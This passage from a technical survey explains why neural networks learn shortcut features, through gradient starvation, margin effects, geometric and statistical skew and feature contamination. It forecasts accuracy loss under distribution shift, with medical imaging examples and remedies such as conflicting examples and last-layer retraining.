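If one feature has raised the margin to 5, a feature the network starts to learn later receives about 1/75 of the signal that the first one received at the start.

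Under logistic loss, the pull toward a larger margin *m* never reaches zero, so training slows but does not strictly stop. Under the hinge loss, used in Shah and colleagues' theorem, the pull is constant up to a margin of 1 and zero beyond it. Under squared error, the pull is 1 − *m*, which also reaches zero at a margin of 1.

Examples that contradict the shortcut keep their pull for longer. If the network follows the shortcut, these examples have a negative margin and a pull between 0.5 and 1. The weights therefore keep changing until the network fits them in some way. There are no such examples when both features always predict the training label correctly.

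### Two features with strengths 3 and 1

Suppose each example has two inputs, *x*₁ = 3*y* and *x*₂ = *y*. Both predict the label *y* perfectly, but the first is three times as large. A linear model computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, with both weights starting at zero. As with amplified features, each input's contribution grows in proportion to the square of its scale, so the first input contributes nine times as much as the second throughout training.

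At a margin of 5, the first feature contributes 4.5 and the second 0.5. The shrinking gradient slows the growth of both equally, so their ratio doesn't change, but the second contribution stays small. If the first feature is missing, the model still predicts the correct label, but with a probability of only 62%. If the two features conflict, it predicts the label that the first one indicates.

Now replace each weight with a product of two weights, as in a simple two-layer network:

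f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂.

All four weights start at 0.01. The gradient for *a*₁ is proportional to *b*₁ and the other way round, so the growth compounds. If *c* is a feature's contribution to the margin, *s* its strength and *g* the pull, then

dc/dt = 2·s·g·c.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, derived an equation of this form for the logit of a small ReLU network. If *g* stays at one half, the solution is

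c(t) = s × 10⁻⁴ × exp(s·t).

The first contribution reaches 1 at *t* ≈ 2.7, when the second is only 0.0015. The ratio is about 670 to 1.

Holding the pull at one half is an approximation, because it falls to 0.27 by the time the margin reaches 1. The same pull multiplies the growth of both features, so its decline changes how long the growth takes but not the ratio. The ratio depends strongly on the starting weights, and is only 31 to 1 if they are 0.1 instead of 0.01.

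The second feature's contribution will almost certainly remain smaller than the first's. For the second's to reach 1, the first's would have to reach 300 million, and under logistic loss the margin grows more slowly than the logarithm of training time.

The example assumes ordinary gradient descent. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares this with an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser that rescales each update so that all its directions are equally large. In two-layer linear networks with small starting weights, gradient descent learns components one by one, from strongest to weakest, while the idealised Muon learns them all at the same speed. But Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, found that Muon learns the components at the same speed only when each update uses the whole training set. With small batches, noise in the gradients brings back one-at-a-time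 learning. For deeper networks, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) says that proving such learning continues throughout training is an open problem.

### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes and colleagues coined the term gradient starvation for cases in which a frequent feature prevents a network from learning a rarer one. Their theorem concerns two features that appear in only one class, one in all of its examples and the other in a fraction λ of them. Under some conditions on the starting weights, the rarer feature contributes at most λ times as much to the logit as the frequent one. If λ is 0.1 and training stops when the network is 99.99% confident about examples with only the frequent feature, its confidence about an example with only the rarer feature is at most 72%.

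Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats and trained a network on the result. It classified 100% of altered test images correctly but only 43.2% of unaltered ones. They attribute this to the frequency of the brightness cue, but brightness is also simpler than the shape of an animal and covers the whole image, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

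Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the term a more general definition. They study very wide networks, whose output is approximately linear in the weights. In such a network, a feature is a direction in weight space, and its strength *s* is the corresponding singular value of the matrix of gradients. Let *z*₂\* be the network's response to feature 2 at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

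dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0,

which means that making feature 1 stronger reduces what the network finally learns about feature 2. They prove that this happens under cross-entropy with weight decay if feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the features are slightly coupled, meaning that they share examples.

A small change in the training data can make a network use only one of two predictive features. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking groups of points in two dimensions. When no straight line separated the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

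Their results on coloured digits are weaker evidence. The colour matched the label in 90% of one training set and 80% of the other, while the digit matched it in 75% of cases. When the link between colour and label was reversed, a standard network was 23.7% accurate. But the best classifier for the training data would also have followed the colour, so starvation is not needed to explain the result. Their experiment with photographs of celebrities is more relevant because hair colour is both the intended feature and the label. A ResNet-50 was 94.6% accurate on average but only 40.4% accurate in its worst group. Blond men, the rarest group, made up 0.85% of the training images.

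The theorem concerns the end of training, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* points out that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show gradients shrinking from step to step. The derivation from logistic loss does show this shrinking.

### How a preference for large margins favours shortcuts

Starvation does not easily explain why a network relies on a shortcut that is wrong for 10% of the training examples, since those examples keep contributing to the gradient. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on data with such a shortcut, another input that always gave the label, and 298 inputs of random noise. The model still relied on the shortcut. Its training loss eventually fell to about 10⁻⁹, so unfinished training was not the cause.

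Their explanation starts from a known property of logistic loss. If a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent moves towards the direction of the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. This is the max-margin solution, and it depends on what each feature costs:

- **The exact feature.** It has size 1, so a margin of 1 requires a weight of 1. The sum of squared weights is 1.
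- **The shortcut.** It has size 10, so a weight of 0.1 is enough, and the squared weight is only 0.01. However, this gives the exceptions a margin of −1.
- **Noise.** The model can correct the exceptions by giving small weights to many noise inputs, which together act as a fingerprint of each exception. To raise *k* exceptions from −1 to 1 with *d* noise inputs, the squared weights must add up to about 4*k*/*d*.

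With 100 exceptions and 10,000 noise inputs, using the shortcut and the noise together carries a penalty of about 0.05, compared with 1 for the exact feature. This calculation ignores chance similarities between examples, which raise the penalty but leave it well below 1. The model therefore uses the shortcut for most examples and memorises the rest. The memorised noise doesn't help with new exceptions, so accuracy on them falls below 50%.

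Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut contributes more than the exact feature if the shortcut is large enough, exceptions to it make up less than a tenth of the data, and there are enough noise inputs for each exception. The result does not require excess capacity, since the model can have fewer weights than training examples. Both features are linear, so the theorem also covers a case that simplicity bias does not.

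If the argument is right, limiting margins should reduce reliance on the shortcut, and Puli and colleagues propose loss functions that limit them. They also suggest that the argument explains why the results of ordinary training depend so much on its settings. On the celebrity photographs, changing the learning rate and weight decay shifted worst-group accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The best run had similar losses on typical examples and exceptions, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

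### Geometric and statistical skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked what makes a linear model use a shortcut it doesn't need. They began with data containing only two inputs, an intended feature that is always right and a shortcut that is usually right. The max-margin solution ignores the shortcut here, because there are no noise inputs that the model could use to memorise the examples where the shortcut is wrong. Real data must therefore contain something else that leads models to use shortcuts, and they identified two possibilities.

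**Geometric skew** arises because fitting more examples requires larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this for handwritten digits and small photographs, though they did not explain it. A model can fit all the examples with the intended feature, which requires large weights. Or it can use the shortcut for the majority and the intended feature only for the exceptions, which requires smaller ones. Let *r* be the size of the weights that fit the exceptions alone, divided by the size of those that fit all the examples. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, the informal version of their theorem says that its weight is at least

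1 − 2√r.

If *r* is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, so a margin of 1 becomes negative. As exceptions become rarer, *r* falls towards zero and the shortcut's weight approaches 1.

**Statistical skew** arises because training ends before the model reaches the max-margin solution. Take the two-input data again, with a shortcut that is right with probability *p*. For the exponential loss exp(−*m*), which behaves much like logistic loss at large margins, Nagarajan and colleagues solved the training equations exactly:

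w_intended + w_shortcut = ln(1 + 2pt)

w_intended − w_shortcut = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

If *p* is 0.9, the shortcut's weight is 17% of the intended feature's at *t* = 1,000 and still 8% at *t* = 1,000,000. If *p* is 1, the two weights stay equal however long training continues.

One experiment isolated this effect in neural networks. It started with equal numbers of typical examples and exceptions, then copied typical examples until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Copies don't change which weights fit the data, so they cannot cause geometric skew. Networks trained on the copied data still relied more on the shortcut, for both digits and photographs. In the two-input model, though, the intended feature always has the larger weight. Statistical skew therefore causes errors there only if the shortcut is also stronger in use than in training, by a factor of about 6 at *t* = 1,000.

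Nagarajan and colleagues also ran two experiments in which they added lines to CIFAR-10 photographs. In one, the line's colour matched the class in half of the training images, and a ResNet lost at least 10% of its accuracy when that link changed. They attribute the loss to geometric skew.

In the other experiment, they added a line to the last colour channel of every image, whatever its class, so the line carried no information about the label. Making the line brighter at test time still reduced accuracy by at least 27%. Their explanation is that the network uses the copy of the photograph in that channel to increase its margins, and that the line changes the same pixels. When the channel contained only the line, brightening the line did not reduce accuracy.

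### Features unrelated to the label

In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that networks can learn useless features even when these do not overlap with useful ones. In their model, core features determine the label, while background features have positive values that do not depend on it. They proved that a two-layer ReLU network trained with stochastic gradient descent learns both kinds, even with weight decay.

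The cause is the ReLU's cut-off at zero. During training, each unit comes to respond mainly to one class, and only examples that activate it can change its incoming weights. For a background feature with an average value of 0.5 and two equally common classes, the expected push on a unit's weight is proportional to:

- **ReLU unit:** 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because only examples of its own class activate it.
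- **Linear unit:** 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, because the pushes from the two classes cancel.

The ReLU unit therefore gives weight to both the background and the core features. If the background values become negative in use, they can push the unit's input below zero and block the core signal. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error on such data stays high while the error on ordinary data becomes very small. A linear network does not have this problem.

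Tests with conflicting inputs can miss this failure because it does not involve zero or reversed correlation between two predictive features. An unrelated background does not predict any label, so it cannot conflict with a feature that does. Shuffling backgrounds among the training images may also miss the failure, because the network has already seen the same range of values. A better test moves the background outside that range.

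The evidence from large networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the internal representations of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that remains relatively accurate under distribution shifts. The copies were about as accurate as CLIP on ordinary data, but on variants of ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and CLIP. This shows that good training targets are not enough to close the gap. It does not show that contamination caused the rest, because the copies were also trained on far fewer kinds of image than CLIP, which could have contributed.

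A control experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues seems to be evidence against the theory, since an unrelated line in its own channel did not affect their ResNet. But the theory assumes a two-layer network and many background features, so it may not apply to a single line in a deeper network.

### Cluster sizes, scattered data and noisy training

Two analyses from 2026 address why a shortcut remains influential after training and what role noise plays. Lim and colleagues study clustered data in which the shortcut gives the correct label in the large clusters. They divide what the network learns into eigenfunctions of its kernel, which are patterns it learns independently of one another. Under squared error, the remaining error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−ηλ*t*), where η is the learning rate. Larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first.

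Learning a pattern first is not the same as relying on it most. In the earlier example of clusters with 45% and 5% of the data, a cluster's eigenvalue is its share of the data plus the variance within clusters. The resulting learning speeds differ from the final weights:

| Variance within clusters | Learning speed, large compared with small | Final weight, large compared with small |
|---|---|---|
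| 0.01 | 7.7 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 5.2 times |

In this model, how early the network learns a feature is a poor guide to how much it ends up relying on it. The network learns the shortcut much earlier than the rest when clusters are tight, but the rest almost catches up. When clusters are scattered, it learns both at similar speeds, yet the shortcut keeps far more influence.

Lim and colleagues also argue that the preference for large margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning. As the penalty on large outputs grows, the decision boundary of logistic loss approaches that of squared error, which still leans towards the large clusters. This is consistent with Puli and colleagues' result. In their data the intended feature gives the label exactly, so squared error can reach zero without the shortcut. It cannot reach zero on scattered clusters, because no linear function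 of the inputs gives exactly +1 or −1 for every example.

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) treat training examples as players that strengthen either a subnetwork for the shortcut or one for the core feature. They prove that updates based on the whole training set favour the shortcut subnetwork in the long run, while updates based on small batches favour the core one. In experiments on coloured digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, while random noise in the images increased it.

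The effect of image noise agrees with Lim and colleagues' result for scattered clusters. Noise plays a different role in Puli and colleagues' argument, where extra inputs help the model memorise exceptions. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) similarly distinguishes wrong labels, noisy observations of a relevant feature and additional irrelevant inputs.

The proof about batch size assumes squared error, two subnetworks that have already separated, and a core feature that always predicts the label correctly. On training data where shape and position both predict every label correctly, both meet Li and colleagues' definition of a core feature, so the theory does not predict which one small batches would favour.

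### Matching the accounts to the observations

| Account | What it explains | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking pull and gradient starvation | Networks neglect a second feature that they could learn | Reliance on a shortcut despite many exceptions |
| Preference for large margins | A large shortcut beats an exact feature, even at almost zero loss | Shortcuts under squared error |
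| Geometric skew | Reliance grows as exceptions become rarer | The effect of copying typical examples |
| Statistical skew | Copying typical examples increases reliance | Errors when the features conflict at their original strength |
| Feature contamination | Unrelated backgrounds can cause errors | The choice between two predictive features |
| Cluster size and variance | The shortcut stays influential under squared error | Which feature a nonlinear network uses when there are no exceptions |
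| Batch noise | Smaller batches reduce reliance on colour in coloured digits | The choice when both features are always right |

When two features both always predict the label correctly, the most useful explanation is that the training signal shrinks as the network fits the labels and that one feature is stronger than the other. This explanation doesn't require examples where either feature fails. The second feature can still affect the weights, though. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that networks trained on stacked digits and photographs respond internally to the photographs. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that some of this information about the photographs later disappears, which a lack of signal alone cannot explain.

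Weight decay is one possible cause. In the two-layer product model, decay of strength *k* changes the growth equation to

dc/dt = 2c(s·g − k).

The stronger feature stops growing when its pull balances the decay, at *g* = *k*/3. For the weaker feature, *s·g* is then a third of *k*, so its contribution shrinks towards zero. In the linear model, however, weight decay leaves the ratio at 9 to 1.

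## How much accuracy is lost when the data change

If a network uses only one feature, its accuracy equals the share of inputs on which that feature points to the correct label, called the feature's agreement rate. Suppose a network uses only position, which matches the label on every training input, on 70% of inputs at a new site, and on 20% at a site where the relation has mostly reversed. Its accuracy is then 100%, 70% and 20%. An engineer can measure the agreement rate without running the network. A labelled sample of 200 inputs from the site is enough to estimate a rate of 70% to within about six percentage points.

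In Wolnitza and Dellen's test with 23% mismatched patterns, a network that used only the pattern should have scored 77%, and theirs scored 75.6%.

### From a reliance test to a forecast

A network that also gives weight to other features may lose less. To forecast its accuracy, an engineer needs its accuracy *A* on inputs where the shortcut agrees with the label and its accuracy *C* on conflicting inputs. If the agreement rate is *a*,

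accuracy in use = a·A + (1 − a)·C.

With two equally common classes, the shuffled accuracy is the average of *A* and *C*, so *C* can be calculated from *A* and the result of a shuffling test. If a network scores 100% on ordinary inputs and 65% when position is shuffled, *C* is 30%.

| Situation | Agreement rate of position | Network that uses only position | Network with *C* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
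| Training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New site | 70% | 70% | 79% |
| Site with a reversed relation | 20% | 20% | 44% |
| Half the inputs from the first row, 30% from the second, 20% from the third | 75% | 75% | 82.5% |

The accuracy forecast for a mixture of sites is the average of the forecasts for each site, weighted by each site's share of the inputs. A network can therefore have an overall accuracy of 82.5% and still be wrong more often than right at one site.

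A channel that fails completely has no agreement rate, because a blank channel doesn't indicate either label. A network that uses only that channel then gives the same answer for every input, so its accuracy is the fraction of inputs in that class. For a network that also uses other channels, the zeroing test gives the expected accuracy. If the second network in the table scores 60% when the position sensor fails, and the sensor fails on 10% of inputs at the new site, the forecast is 0.9 × 79% + 0.1 × 60%, or 77.1%.

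These forecasts assume that only the shortcut's relation to the label changes. If the images at the new site are also blurred, *A* and *C* may both fall. If the network follows the shortcut more in one class than in the other, a change in class frequencies will also alter the result, so doing the calculation separately for each class is safer.

### Attraction, switch and failure

A shortcut can gain weight in training without determining the predictions, and even one that does determine them may not cause extra errors. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, works out when each happens in a model with two inputs. The label *Y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The intended feature *Z* and the shortcut *S* also take the values +1 and −1, and their errors are independent. Li measures each feature by its correlation with the label, which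 is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so agreement rates of 100%, 70% and 20% correspond to correlations of 1, 0.4 and −0.6.

Let γ be the intended feature's correlation, which is the same at every site. Let ρ_train be the shortcut's average correlation across the training sites and ρ_test its correlation at the site of use. The learner is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and its prediction is the sign of w_Z·Z + w_S·S.

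- **Attraction** happens whenever ρ_train is positive. Starting from a model that uses only *Z*, giving *S* a small positive weight lowers the training loss. But if *Z* is always right and *S* is sometimes wrong, Li proves that w_S stays smaller than w_Z. The model then makes no errors at any site, even where the shortcut is reversed. Its average margin, w_Z + ρ_test·w_S, does shrink there.
- **The switch** happens when ρ_train is greater than γ. Now w_S is larger than w_Z, and since both inputs have size 1, the prediction follows *S* every time.
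- **Failure** also requires ρ_test to be less than γ. A model that has switched is then less accurate than one that follows *Z*, by (γ − ρ_test)/2. If ρ_test is negative, it does worse than guessing.

Li's numerical example has γ = 0.55 and ρ_train = 0.80, so the trained model follows the shortcut.

| Where the model is used | Correlation of the shortcut | Accuracy of the trained model | Accuracy of following *Z* | Effect of the switch |
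|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sites | 0.80 | 90% | 77.5% | gains 12.5 points |
| First test site | 0.70 | 85% | 77.5% | gains 7.5 points |
| Second test site | −0.30 | 35% | 77.5% | loses 42.5 points |

The same model does better than the intended rule at one site and fails badly at another. Only ρ_test differs between the sites, and the training data don't contain it. More training data would only make the learner more likely to choose the shortcut. Li shows that a learner that chooses between the two rules by counting training errors picks the shortcut with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−n(ρ_train − γ)²/8), where *n* is the number of examples. With 600 examples and the values above, this lower bound is 99%.

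Neither theorem applies if both features are always right in training. *Z* and *S* are identical on every training example, so the penalty makes their weights equal and the score is zero on an input where they conflict. In a real network, differences in scale or simplicity break this tie. They can also make the network switch to the shortcut before the shortcut becomes the more accurate feature. Hermann and colleagues' networks relied more on a strongly amplified shortcut that was right 85% of the time than on a core feature that was right 90% of the time. The condition that ρ_train exceeds γ therefore holds only for features that are equally easy to use.

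### Redundancy in real data

A large loss of accuracy when a shortcut fails is avoidable only if the inputs contain something else the network could have used. Images contain a great deal of other usable information. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues, 2024) split images into frequency bands, from gradual changes in brightness to fine detail. The researchers trained a network on ImageNet photographs reduced to one band of fine detail, with frequencies between 30 and 45. People could not recognise the pictures, but the network classified 65% of the test images correctly. The researchers found similar redundancy in estimating depth and motion and in telling apart the calls of birds and macaques.

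Ordinary training makes poor use of this redundancy. When Ramesh and colleagues trained a network on complete photographs and then removed all frequencies below 30 from the test images, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Some of this loss may occur because the filtered images are unfamiliar to the network, a problem whenever an experimenter removes a channel, but a user whose camera failed in this way would lose the same accuracy whatever the cause. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that training takes a very long time to fit the weaker components. In CIFAR-10, five of the 3,072 directions in which images can vary account for 90% of the variance, leaving 10% for the other 3,067.

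In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) looked for redundancy among pixels. They gradually removed pixels from each CIFAR-10 image, keeping those that best supported the network's own prediction, until 5% remained. The results below are for a ResNet-18.

| Pixels shown at test time | Network trained on full images | Network trained on the same kind of subset |
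|---|---|---|
| All | 95.2% | |
| 5% selected with the network's help | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 5% selected at random | 10.1% | 51.3% |

Four people who tried to classify the selected 5% were right 19% of the time.

The 95% in the last column probably overstates how much information the pixel values contain. The selection kept pixels that supported the first network's answer, so their positions may let a second network infer that answer. Random selection avoids this problem, and a network trained on randomly selected pixels was still right five times as often as guessing. The network trained on full images did no better than guessing on the same pixels.

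The pixels selected for one network also worked poorly for other networks trained on full images. A second ResNet-18, trained from a different random start, correctly classified only 25.8% of the pixel subsets selected for the first. Two networks with the same held-out accuracy can therefore lose very different amounts of accuracy when part of an image is missing.

### Hospitals, views and chest drains

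*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) trained a network on pooled X-rays from two hospitals. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

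A separate network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites. The information was therefore available, but a model can encode the scanner or the hospital without relying on it (*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, 2026). Zech and colleagues therefore changed how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data, while keeping the overall share of cases at 5%, and tested the resulting networks on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

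| Pneumonia in the training data | AUC on new images from the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Original data: 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Recognising the hospital raised the score only when patients came from different hospitals. All the Indiana patients came from one hospital system, so recognising it could not help the network rank them. The same is true within each training hospital, where the network trained on the original data had an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. These two figures were available before any external test and were a much better guide to the 0.815 in Indiana than the pooled 0.931. The external figures are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The drop from 0.732 to 0.641 suggests that the stronger shortcut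 also made the network learn less about the lungs, but the confidence intervals overlap.

The same problem can occur within a single hospital. Zech and colleagues found that networks could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency department images without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients.

Some shortcuts are signs of treatment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network on images in which 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the others did not. Its AUC was 0.995 on test images where every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did, and 0.226 when this pattern was reversed. A network that used only the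 drain would have scored 1 and 0. The AUC of large pretrained medical models with a small trained classifier on top fell less, from about 0.9 to between 0.57 and 0.64.

This loss affects the patients who most need the diagnosis, those with a collapsed lung and no drain. It may be smaller in ordinary X-rays, because Kina and Petersen kept only images for which another classifier made a confident prediction about the drain. The AUC of 0.226 also understates what the network had learned about the lungs, because the drain had more influence on its scores. When Kina and Petersen adjusted the scores separately for patients with and without a drain, the AUC on the conflicting images rose to 0.73.

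In *Stable but Wrong* (2026), Zhang, Ren and colleagues selected chest X-rays so that every enlarged heart in the training data came from a front-to-back exposure and every normal heart from a back-to-front one. The network's accuracy was 97.9% on images with the same link and about 40% on images with the link reversed. A network that used only the view would have scored close to zero on the reversed images, so this one had also learned something else. For a hospital where the view matched the diagnosis in 70% of patients, the formula for accuracy in use gives 0.7 × 97.9% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 81%. The selected set had only 433 images, so both accuracy figures in this calculation are rough.

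### What an external test can miss

A network that does well at a new hospital may still be using a shortcut, because the shortcut can hold there too, as it does at the first test site in Li's example. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on data in which all the COVID-19 images came from one collection and all the others from another, so any difference between the collections was fully predictive. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals.

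DeGrave and colleagues traced part of the loss to the markers that show the left and right sides of the body. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. But some of the remaining performance may have come from shortcuts too. In both datasets, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images, and the difference was similar. Networks could also detect the patient's sex and the direction of the exposure in both. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease.

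If the original data contain some exceptions to the shortcut, an engineer can estimate the loss without visiting another hospital. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, used notes from earlier hospital stays to estimate how likely each patient was to have a given diagnosis before the X-ray. They then weighted each test example by

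w = P(y) / P(y | c),

where *y* is the diagnosis and *c* is the estimate from the notes. If 10% of all patients have the disease but a patient's notes suggest a probability of 50%, the weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if the patient has it and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if not. The weighted test set imitates a population in which medical history does not predict the diagnosis.

The X-ray models did worse on the weighted test set, and worse still when Wang and colleagues compared sick and healthy patients with nearly identical estimates. They caution that high-risk patients may simply be harder to diagnose from an X-ray, so a shortcut may not explain all of the loss. Weighting also fails when a shortcut is fully predictive, because it relies on giving more weight to rare combinations of shortcut and label, and the data then contain no examples of those combinations.

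### Tumours in infrared images

A network can also lose accuracy by using one valid feature and neglecting the others. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) compares networks trained to find prostate tumours in two kinds of image of the same tissue. One was the usual colour image of stained tissue, and the other was a ten-channel infrared image, which records how strongly the tissue absorbs different wavelengths and so reflects its chemistry. On new patients, the networks were 83.9% accurate with stained images but only 76.4% with infrared ones.

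The infrared images did contain the missing information. When Oh and colleagues used another network to convert them into artificial stained images, a classifier trained on the results reached 83.2% accuracy. To find out what the infrared classifier had learned, they replaced each image with its average spectrum, which removed all spatial detail, and trained new networks on the result. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, whereas the same treatment of the stained images lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. The networks trained on full infrared images therefore used little more than the average chemistry of the tissue.

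The researchers attribute this to how well the spectrum predicts the training labels. A network trained on only the average spectrum classified 82.6% of the training examples correctly, so a full network that used the spectrum had few errors left to correct by learning the tissue's structure. The colours of stained tissue predict the labels less well, so networks trained on stained images went on to learn other features. Networks trained on single infrared bands also responded less to fine detail when the band predicted the label better, which supports this explanation.

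An average over the whole image hides a small tumour, and the infrared networks did much worse than the stained-image networks when the tumour filled only a small part of the image. A clinic that looks for early or scattered tumours should therefore expect a larger loss than the overall 7.5-point gap. Oh and colleagues tried 19 general-purpose changes to training or architecture, and none raised accuracy by more than 4.0 points.

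The tissue came from only 14 patients, and the confidence intervals for the two kinds of image overlap slightly. Experts marked the tumours on the stained images, which may favour networks trained on those images. The result may not extend to tasks with richer labels, since spatial context did help in another study that labelled infrared images pixel by pixel.

### Forecasting the loss from training dynamics

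Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, asks whether a collapse in accuracy on changed data can be predicted during training. The task was to sort handwritten digits into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and a coloured pixel in the corner always indicated the correct group. In many training runs, a small convolutional network was at first equally accurate with and without the pixel, and the two accuracies diverged only later.

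Monin recorded nine quantities at each training step, including the loss, the size of the gradient and the network's average confidence. For the most recent 100 steps, he summarised each quantity by its current value, mean, standard deviation and slope. A logistic regression then used these 36 numbers to predict whether a lasting gap of more than five percentage points would open within the next 200 steps.

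| Information used | Accuracy on new runs of the convolutional network | Accuracy on a fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| Training time only | 50% | 50% |
| All nine quantities | 74% | 58% |
| Confidence and entropy of the predictions | 66% | 65% |
| Sizes and changes of the weights and gradients | 65% | 38% |

Half of the test cases came shortly before a gap and half came earlier, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In runs where no gap opened, the full predictor, which saw the recent history as well as the current values, raised a false warning 3% of the time, compared with at least 75% for a version that saw only the current values.

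The warning signal is real, but it was tested under favourable conditions. Monin left out runs in which the gap opened before there was enough history. The warning also transferred poorly to the second architecture unless it used only confidence and entropy. Every fully connected run in that test developed a gap, so the rate of false warnings there is unknown. The predictor forecasts when a gap will open, but not how large it will become.

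The test images lacked the pixel in every run, so a predictor trained on these runs can use growing reliance on the pixel to predict errors. If the pixel remained unchanged in deployment, the same training run would lead to no loss of accuracy, and if its colours swapped meaning, the loss could be much greater. Training dynamics may therefore reveal that a network is coming to rely on a shortcut, but the size of the loss still depends on the agreement rate in deployment.

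Training the predictor also required images without the pixel, because Monin used them to determine when each gap opened. An engineer who has such images can test the network on them directly. The method would save work only if a predictor trained on known shortcuts also worked for unknown ones, which nobody has yet shown.

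## How to make a network use more than one feature

If ordinary training leaves a useful feature unused, the designer has to change the data, the training procedure or the trained network. The right change depends on whether the designer expects the shortcut to start misleading, in which case the network should ignore it, or expects one feature to go missing, in which case the network should be able to use either. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training made networks use the harder features. The remedies below have done better, but most need something an ordinary training set lacks.

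| Remedy | What the designer needs | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Add conflicting examples | new or edited examples, labelled by the intended feature | a misleading shortcut |
| Blank channels at random | separate channels | a missing channel |
| Retrain the last layer | a small set in which the shortcut does not predict the label | a misleading shortcut, if the network has learned the intended feature |
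| Group-robust training | the shortcut's value for every training example, and some exceptions | a misleading shortcut |
| Spectral decoupling | only the training set | a misleading shortcut, in some cases |

### Adding examples in which the features conflict

An example in which the features conflict fills one of the empty cells in the table of stars and moons, and its label shows which feature is right. If the features have separate channels, the designer can make such examples from existing training data by replacing one example's position channel with another's and keeping the label that belongs to the shape. With two equally common classes, shuffling position in 20% of the training examples creates a conflict in 10% of the training set.

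A few training examples that break a shortcut may not change which feature a network uses. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits in five classes. Each class had its own colour, and they varied how many training images had another class's colour. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group of test images with the same class and colour.

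| Training images with another class's colour | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 0% |
| 0.5% | 0% |
| 5% | 40.8% |
| 10% | 66.0% |
| 20% | 85.1% |
| 80%, so that colour carries no information | 94.5% |

The share of exceptions needed also depends on the network. In Wolnitza and Dellen's experiment, a share that was enough for a shallow network was too small for a deeper one.

Language tasks can require far more examples that a shortcut cannot solve. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT, an early language model, to answer questions about a text. They studied five shortcuts one at a time, with training sets of 4,000 or 5,000 examples. For each shortcut, they varied the share of examples it could not solve, to find the share at which the model did equally well on questions the shortcut could solve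 and questions it could not.

| Shortcut | Share of examples it must fail on |
|---|---|
| Look for the answer in the first sentence | 70% |
| Choose the option that contains a telltale word | 80% |
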